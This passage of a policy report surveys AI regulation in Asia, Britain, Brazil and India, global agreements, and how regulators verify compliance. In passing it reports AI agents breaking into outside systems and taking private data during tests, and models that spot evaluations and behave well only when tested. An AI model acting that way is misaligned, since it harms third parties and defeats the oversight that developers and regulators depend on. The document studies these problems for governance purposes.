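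According to an analysis published by the University of Cologne, companies must show a reminder to every user who has been talking to an AI companion for two hours without a break, and a pop-up warning to anyone who seems to be becoming dependent. They may not prolong the conversation to stop a user from leaving. They must also assess the service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 active users a month.

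The final version of the Chinese rule softened several of the draft's requirements but strengthened the protection of children. AI Safety in China reports that children under 14 need a parent's consent and that companies may not offer virtual partners to any minor. New York and California require reminders and crisis procedures but let children use companion chatbots. The Chinese rule reduces privacy, because a company can detect dependence only by monitoring very personal conversations, and Chinese companies have little power to refuse if the police ask for them.

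Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI to China's Cybersecurity Law, a national statute. The article commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives developers no detailed instructions, so it mainly provides a firmer legal basis for later rules. Other amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

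### A framework for more extreme risks

Chinese officials discuss larger-scale dangers mostly in a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated every September since 2024. Version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on information content.

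TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which replaced the previous version in September 2026, warns in its preface that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also asks whether models that improve themselves could develop faster than people can foresee or control. One appendix covers managing the risks of agents. A separate 90-page report from a major Chinese standards body maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China.

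Companies cannot be fined for ignoring the framework, but it may indicate what rules will come next. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the annual updates to maintain its influence over AI policy. The committee that writes the updates also writes the technical standards for registering chatbots, and could add tests for dangerous abilities to those standards without a new law.

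### What is known of enforcement in China

The CAC enforces its rules partly through campaigns. Xinhua reported that by 2 September 2026, its latest campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The targets included false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content harmful to children. Some accounts had used cloned faces and voices to pose as public figures. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) summarises another set of cases, which the CAC published on 15 September. One concerned the labelling of AI-made content, and another concerned an intermediary that connected customers to large AI models.

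These figures show that the CAC can act on a scale that Western regulators don't attempt, but not how much harm it prevented. The CAC reported them through a state news agency, without separating fraud or sexual images from political speech. Chinese officials have also accused people who were right of spreading falsehoods. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for "untrue" statements after he warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

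Less is known about the checks before release. The CAC publishes the names of services it registers but not those it turns down. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. China's system for controlling what chatbots say is much more developed than its system for testing whether they could help someone cause harm.

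### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies to foreign companies (Cooley, 2026). Its three main parts are rules for "high-impact" uses, safety duties for the most powerful models, and transparency rules for generative AI (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026). Companies must provide human oversight in fields such as healthcare and nuclear safety, and label products that use generative AI (Ynet, *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*, 2026).

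South Korea's safety duties apply only to a model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and also meets criteria for how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model whose training compute falls between the EU's threshold and South Korea's is a systemic-risk model in the EU but is outside the Korean category. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is in this range. If a model that qualifies in South Korea also has a high-impact use, both the safety duties and the duties for high-impact uses apply, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

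Enforcement has barely begun. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which, according to Chambers, it will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional circumstances. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 (Park, 2026). That would matter little to Google, but the government can also issue corrective orders, which could require changes to a product.

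Korean start-ups complain that the Act is vague. Some observers have warned that smaller firms might move to Japan, where the rules are lighter, according to DigiconAsia, but no one has measured this. The Act also has no system for reporting serious incidents, although the government was consulting on one possible remedy in the summer. Financial companies can report incidents under separate, voluntary guidelines.

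Japan's AI Promotion Act, in force since 2025, is much closer to an industrial strategy. It set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national AI plan. Businesses are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and can issue guidance, but the Act contains no fines.

Japanese companies may still feel obliged to follow that guidance. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies understand advice from a ministry to mean "obey". The government's purchasing guideline adds commercial pressure, because officials must check a supplier's system before release and again after a major model update. These pressures work well on companies that want government contracts or depend on a ministry's goodwill, but an American developer that does neither has much less reason to comply.

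### Britain, Brazil and India

Britain has no general AI law. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply common principles in their own fields, so Ofcom handles AI on social networks and financial regulators handle it in banks. Schwab and colleagues found 44 British provisions on general-purpose AI, more than anywhere else in their study except the EU and Australia. Twelve are binding, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the company that provides a model.

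Guidance from an established regulator can have more force than its legal status suggests. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience. A bank that ignored it could expect questions at its next meeting with supervisors, but financial regulators have no such supervisory relationship with OpenAI.

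The AI Security Institute tests developers' models for dangerous abilities, measures how much they help people with harmful tasks and tries to defeat their safeguards. It has no statutory powers and can test only the models that companies choose to submit. If it found a model too dangerous to release, it could warn the company and ministers but could not stop the release. The EU, by contrast, has strong legal powers but few staff to use them.

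Brazil has a far more ambitious bill, which would place binding duties on developers. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but Schwab and colleagues found it still in committee on 30 July 2026. Brazil has meanwhile adopted narrower binding rules. For example, courts must report serious problems with their own generative AI within 72 hours, and the electoral authority restricts AI-made campaign material. These rules address specific problems in institutions the authorities already control, which may explain why they were adopted while the general bill remained in committee.

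India published AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025 instead of proposing a general AI law. The guidelines recommend that a person approve any critical action by an autonomous system, and that a national database collect incident reports without penalising the people who submit them. Fear of punishment can discourage reporting, so this is a sensible way to learn about failures, but it gives a careless company little reason to change.

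India's binding rules target online platforms. Under amendments of February 2026, a platform that fails to deal properly with unlawful AI-made content can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection that normally stops people from suing it over what its users post. Losing that protection is a much bigger threat to a large platform than a Korean fine.

| Country | Main approach | Status | Duty on the model's developer |
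|---|---|---|---|
| China | Separate rules for each use | In force | Security assessment and registration before a public launch |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force, fines mostly postponed | Safety duties for the most powerful models |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act and guidance | In force, no fines | General duty to cooperate with the government |
| Britain | Existing regulators and voluntary testing | No general AI law as of July 2026 | None specific to general-purpose models |
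| Brazil | General AI bill and narrower rules | Bill in committee as of July 2026 | Risk assessment, evaluation and incident reports, if the bill passes |
| India | Voluntary guidelines and platform rules | Platform rules in force | None specific to general-purpose models |

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues covers twenty jurisdictions, including South Korea, Japan, Britain, Brazil and India. None was home to a company that had trained a model above California's frontier threshold. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded the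 absence as a finding. They used an AI model to propose most of the entries, and a researcher checked each against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of the four areas, which suggests broad agreement on what needs attention. But only 85 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification were binding, and most of the 136 let organisations assess themselves.

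The study's main finding is that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A later section is not quite consistent with this, because it counts Article 30 of South Korea's Act as such a requirement. The main finding seems more accurate, since Article 30 only tells companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI certified before they offer it. South Korea does require developers of the most powerful models to assess risks, but the study counts this separately from testing the model.

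The 22% figure probably understates how much pressure companies face. In Chile, a consumer agency recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI. Companies resisted at first, but an expert told the researchers that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's non-binding guidance on AI could lose its licence.

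The study also deliberately excludes China and the United States, military and national security rules, companies' own promises, and court decisions. It omits ordinary laws on fraud, privacy or negligence unless they specifically address AI-made material, so it undercounts countries that rely on existing law. It records what the rules require, not whether anyone obeys them. A long voluntary guideline can produce more entries than one strict sentence in a statute. The study bases its categories partly on the EU AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete than it might with different categories.

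### Can a country without a frontier developer influence one?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should largely stop trying to influence American AI developers. He considers the EU AI Act the best such attempt and says it is faltering. If a European rule became really burdensome, a developer could ask the American government to retaliate. The EU's privacy law succeeded partly because few politicians were paying attention while officials built it, but every government now treats AI as a strategic interest. Leicht also thinks the effort does harm, because American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as a foreign import, and because safety advocates lose influence at home when they put a global mission ahead of their own country's interests.

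Leicht recommends that these countries prepare for AI that they cannot stop. They could invest in defences against cyberattacks and other misuse, since criminals are likely to target rich countries that are slow to protect themselves. They also need an economic plan. If American AI replaces many workers in the United States, the US government can tax the companies that profit and support the people who lose their jobs, but a country that hosts none of those companies has far less to tax.

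Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the twenty jurisdictions have already made the change that Leicht recommends. The great majority of their rules govern how public bodies, banks and online platforms use AI. The researchers see this as a different design rather than a failed attempt to copy the EU. They also see an opportunity for legislatures to give their existing evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings, which would not require a treaty.

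The reply corrects the impression that these countries are busy trying to control foreign laboratories, but it doesn't show that they could if they tried. It also covers only part of Leicht's proposal, because the study did not measure spending on defences or plans for lost jobs. A country could have dozens of rules on AI use and still lack both.

Recent events suggest that Leicht is too pessimistic about some demands. Indonesia and Malaysia, neither of which hosts a frontier developer, temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 because of the sexual images it generated, and restored access after X promised stronger safeguards. X was also under pressure from Europe and California, so it is impossible to say how much the two blocks achieved on their own. But the demand was easy for X to meet, the harm was obvious, and few politicians anywhere wanted to defend the images. None of that would be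 true if Malaysia asked OpenAI to delay a new model for three months of biological testing.

Leicht's argument is harder to apply to the EU, whose market is large enough that most leading American developers signed its Code. But the EU has not yet used its new powers to fine any of them or restrict a model. If the Commission can make a developer change a model over the developer's objections, Leicht's argument will be much weaker for large markets. It would still hold for a country such as Kenya or Chile, which would do better to have its few AI specialists protect its own banks and hospitals than repeat tests whose results the EU or Britain can share.

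Leicht sees one way for these countries to gain real influence over AI development, which is to build frontier models themselves. In an interview with Reed, Leicht estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. A government that paid for a model could set safety rules for it before training began, but would also have a new reason to keep those rules from slowing the project.

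## What have governments agreed globally?

A country with little influence over AI developers may gain some by acting with other countries. Governments have met regularly about advanced AI since 2023 and have produced one treaty, a code of conduct and many declarations. Only the treaty would be legally binding, and it is not yet in force.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI binds governments rather than companies. A country that joins must ensure that its public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks throughout a system's life, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. If a welfare office used AI to cut someone's benefits, the country would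 have to ensure that the person had enough information to contest the decision and an authority to complain to. The country must also set up independent oversight and report to the other members within two years, but the convention does not provide for inspectors or fines.

Negotiators disagreed most about private companies, which the United States wanted to leave out and the EU wanted to include. Under the compromise, the convention fully covers companies that act for a public body. For other companies, each country declares whether it will apply the convention's duties to them or deal with the risks another way. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the duties to companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, so the convention adds little for companies that already follow the Act.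 Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" without naming any.

The convention exempts national security, defence, and research on systems that are not yet available for use. But the research exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, a limit the EU AI Act does not clearly set. The Hugging Face break-in fits that wording well, since OpenAI's agents took private data during a test. Even so, the convention would have placed no direct duty on OpenAI. It would have required the American government to deal with the risk, but only if the United States had ratified it.

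As of 23 October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the missing ratifications all came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The United States signed under President Biden, but its signature does not oblige it to carry out the treaty.

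### The G7 code and what companies report

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code was developed through the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started that May. It lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, sharing information about incidents, protecting models from theft and labelling AI-made content.

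At first nobody collected evidence that companies were following the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, in which companies answer the same questions and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and some much smaller firms.

In the reports, companies mostly describe their procedures, including how they look for risks, whether they hire outsiders to attack their models, who is responsible for safety and how people can report a flaw. The OECD's review of the first round found that tools for labelling AI-made content were still rare outside a few large companies. The framework does not require test scores, and nobody audits the answers, so a reader can learn that two companies test their models for dangerous biological capabilities but not which model is safer. Small developers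 can learn from the reports how larger ones organise their safety work, but regulators would need far more information.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The table shows how the subjects and signatories changed over the next three summits.

| Summit | Main subjects | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
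| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, public benefit, sustainability | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and economic development | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

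The Bletchley declaration identified particular safety risks from frontier AI, including misuse and loss of control. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The hosts of the Paris summit dropped "safety" from its name, and US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, Britain partly because it thought the text did not address national security enough.

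The New Delhi declaration has the most signatories and the weakest commitments. It endorses secure and trustworthy AI in general terms and leaves every step voluntary. The United States could therefore sign it even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The move away from safety also reflected what many of the newer participants wanted, since a government whose citizens can barely get access to AI has good reason to discuss computing power before rogue agents.

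### Who supplies the facts

Governments are unlikely to agree on limits for AI if they disagree about what it can do, so the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, which makes no policy recommendations. It lists over 30 countries and organisations that nominated members of its advisory panel, including China but not the United States.

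The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members are to summarise the evidence once a year without prescribing policy, and they do not cover military AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio co-chairs the panel and also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. The report's second edition has a narrower focus, on risks at the frontier, partly to avoid repeating the panel's work.

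The same UN resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue is open to every UN member, unlike the G7 process and the early summits. It is a forum for discussion and cannot adopt binding rules.

A network of government AI testers launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. In late 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

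The network's main products are joint tests. In one, led by Singapore, members tried harmful requests on two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. In another, they tested agents for fraud, data leaks and hacking, and examined how choices such as the number of attempts affected the results. Such choices matter because an international limit on hacking ability would mean little if testers in one country gave a model one attempt at each task while testers in another gave it fifty. The network cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

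### The calls of autumn 2026

The break-ins by AI agents that summer led governments to take up AI safety again. On 21 September, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which refers to AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed.

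The call asks companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. But only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories could do so in their own countries. Its most ambitious request is for UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

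Two days later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed a Security Council meeting on AI. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei recommended starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify compliance. The United States rejected international controls at the meeting, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump also brought executives together that month to sign an agreement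 based mainly on self-regulation.

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the next attempt on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) notes that the text stayed open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

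The developers who signed promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to be able to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is the most useful part, because it covers the stage when the summer's break-ins happened and where the EU's authority is most doubtful. But a shutdown mechanism works only if someone notices the problem, and OpenAI took days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

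Other promises are weaker. The September call was for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, but the Paris Call commits developers to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The companies had to sign this text, which may explain the softer wording. Governments and companies agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. They agree only to explore whether a permanent mechanism for cooperation would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and it contains no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk. Britain wants to take the subject to the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

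On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres also wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the makers of AI should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

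Governments can agree on another declaration within a year, but probably not on a treaty. The Council of Europe's negotiators took about two years to agree on the text of their treaty, which is still not in force more than two years later. Guterres also leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to press for the framework.

### Why a binding agreement is hard

A treaty on frontier models would achieve little without the United States and China. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced limits on general-purpose models. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. It would have given China more influence over global rules at a time when the United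 States was rejecting them.

Each government fears that the other would keep building in secret. Suppose a country gains G if it breaks an agreement undetected and loses L if it is caught, for instance because its rival stops complying too. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating does not pay when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If G is 2 and L is 8, to use invented values, inspectors only need to catch more than 20% of violations. But if a government believes that a secret lead in AI would be decisive, and puts G at 72, they must catch more than 90%. So as governments come to see AI as more powerful, they need an agreement more, but it becomes harder to enforce.

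Inspection is difficult too. Inspectors can count missile silos by satellite, but a trained model is a file that can be copied, and the chips that train it also run ordinary business software. An inspector who learned enough to judge a model might also learn trade or military secrets. Companies hold most of the information about what their models can do. According to Schwab and colleagues, researchers at the think tank Chatham House conclude that meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if governments can build on existing institutions. Governments have so far responded to the summer's break-ins with declarations, without taking on any obligations.

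A more hopeful view in Schwab and colleagues' review comes from Hodes (2026), who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared tests, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. The network's joint tests are a small example. But companies can also converge on weaker promises, as several did in 2026 when they dropped their pledges to pause.

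Countries also have very different stakes in an agreement. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji (2026) document how international AI governance has marginalised the priorities of the "Global Majority", the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America where most people live. They see national and regional strategies as the most practical way to change this. The Council of Europe's treaty illustrates the problem. Eleven non-member countries helped negotiate it, including five from Latin America but none from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

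This exclusion is unfair and makes agreement less likely. Bengio and colleagues estimate that across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, fewer than 10% of people use AI. Governments there may see little benefit in limits that protect the position of current AI leaders, even though an AI-assisted epidemic would reach their citizens too. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. A similar offer worked for the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, richer countries later agreed to help pay their costs, and every country eventually joined.

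### Starting with a few red lines

Some campaigners want governments to agree on a few prohibitions first. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, a deadline they will almost certainly miss. Its suggestions included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, on using AI for mass surveillance, and on systems that can copy themselves without permission.

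The case for this approach is that rivals can agree to avoid an outcome neither wants, even if they disagree about almost everything else. Biden and Xi did this in their understanding on nuclear weapons. Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, also agreed on a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before armies used it widely, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. A short list would also take less time to negotiate than a full code for frontier models.

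Critics doubt that the easiest prohibitions would add much. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method, so the ban that Amodei suggested would largely repeat it. The convention also has no inspectors to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. Requiring developers to test whether their models give out dangerous biological information, and to block those answers, would add more than another weapons ban but would be much harder to negotiate.

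A ban on an ability is harder to define than a ban on a use. Models improve gradually, and Anthropic found that its own thresholds for dangerous biology were ambiguous. Many abilities also have good uses. OpenAI's Astra model, for example, reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A treaty that banned models above that threshold would have denied defenders a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation also apply to bans on abilities.

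These objections are weaker against bans on particular behaviour. A developer has no legitimate need for an agent that breaks into strangers' computers during a test or copies itself to outside servers, and either act can leave records for investigators to examine. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which abilities to prohibit. The EU did this when it banned systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and other countries could adopt the same ban before deciding what to do about frontier models.

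## How can a regulator tell whether a company complies?

Regulators can learn what a developer is doing from its publications, outside tests, audits, incident reports and whistleblowers. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer may also leave records, but they help a regulator only if the company keeps them and the regulator knows to ask for them.

California is the main American test of how these tools work together. Its "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Governor Newsom convened. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise. It requires them to disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims.

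Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step, mainly because it produces evidence that later laws can use. They recommend that California build up organisations that can evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also recommend that the state prepare for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. They expect early decisions, such as how detailed a company's framework must be and how officials sort incident reports, to shape the system for years.

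So far California has trusted companies more than it has checked on them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directs the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no specific power to investigate them. The state also has to compete with the companies for staff. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

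### What companies disclose

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years. Outsiders therefore have a fixed record of what a company has said to compare with later events.

A company cannot disclose a danger it never looked for. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that companies' disclosures neglected important risks and that the companies' external reviewers were not truly independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without independent checks, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its concern is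 reasonable, because an attorney general who has only the company's own account will rarely notice a breach unless an incident or a leak contradicts that account.

### Why passing a test proves little

Outside evaluators can find dangers that a company missed or played down, if they have enough access and time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI, the federal testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year and developers released twenty models, half the models would be released without a completed evaluation.

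Even a completed test may poorly predict how a model behaves in real use, a problem known as the evaluation gap. One cause is that people use models differently from testers, as the British medical trial showed. Another is that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in the tests, as Bengio and colleagues report. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

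Suppose, as an invented example, that a model would do something dangerous in 1% of real tasks of a certain kind. Evaluators who ran 300 realistic tests would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if the model recognises 80% of the tests as tests and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of all the tests, and the chance of catching it falls to about 45%.

A failed test is still strong evidence of danger, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety. A law that relies on testing should therefore treat a pass as provisional and require monitoring after release, repeat tests when new evidence appears, and evaluator access to records of real use. Anthropic, for example, discovered its models' break-ins only by reviewing old records.

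### Audits

Auditors can check whether a company does what its framework promises, which outsiders can't tell from reading the framework. Illinois requires an independent audit every year. California Governor Newsom signed two related laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state certify "independent verification organizations" that assess models for risk, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

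These laws will take time to put into practice. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for the verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 for the work on auditors. It also tells them to study whether large developers should have to host verifiers inside their laboratories. A verifier on site could see unreleased models and problems that a yearly visitor would miss, but might grow too friendly with the staff.

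An audit can only be as demanding as the standard it applies, as New York City's law on hiring software showed. On 18 November, California Governor Newsom's administration recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Auditors also need evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require companies to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. If a company deletes an agent's logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives six months later may be unable to work out what the agent did.

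### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what a company left out of its documents. Under SB 53, if a protected employee shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also update employees who report anonymously each month on the investigation, and must normally share employees' reports with their directors every quarter.

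*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for these protections and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed agents passing messages to one another might not qualify. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, covers the protections in both Californian and EU law.

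From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblowers' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents. A low count could mean either that companies are behaving well or that employees are afraid to report problems.

### Which incidents must a company report?

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The word "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the definition would exclude a lot of hacking. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is legally binding.

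*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the Act sets fixed deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents with high-risk systems, but none for models with systemic risk. The Code sets deadlines for those models. The Commission has published a reporting template. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

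New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives companies less time to report one, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. New York's reporting period can also start earlier, when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

| | What counts | Deadline | Who must be told |
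|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | The same |
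| California SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test for this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; within the 24 hours, a suitable authority such as the police |
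| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

### An agent in a hospital's records

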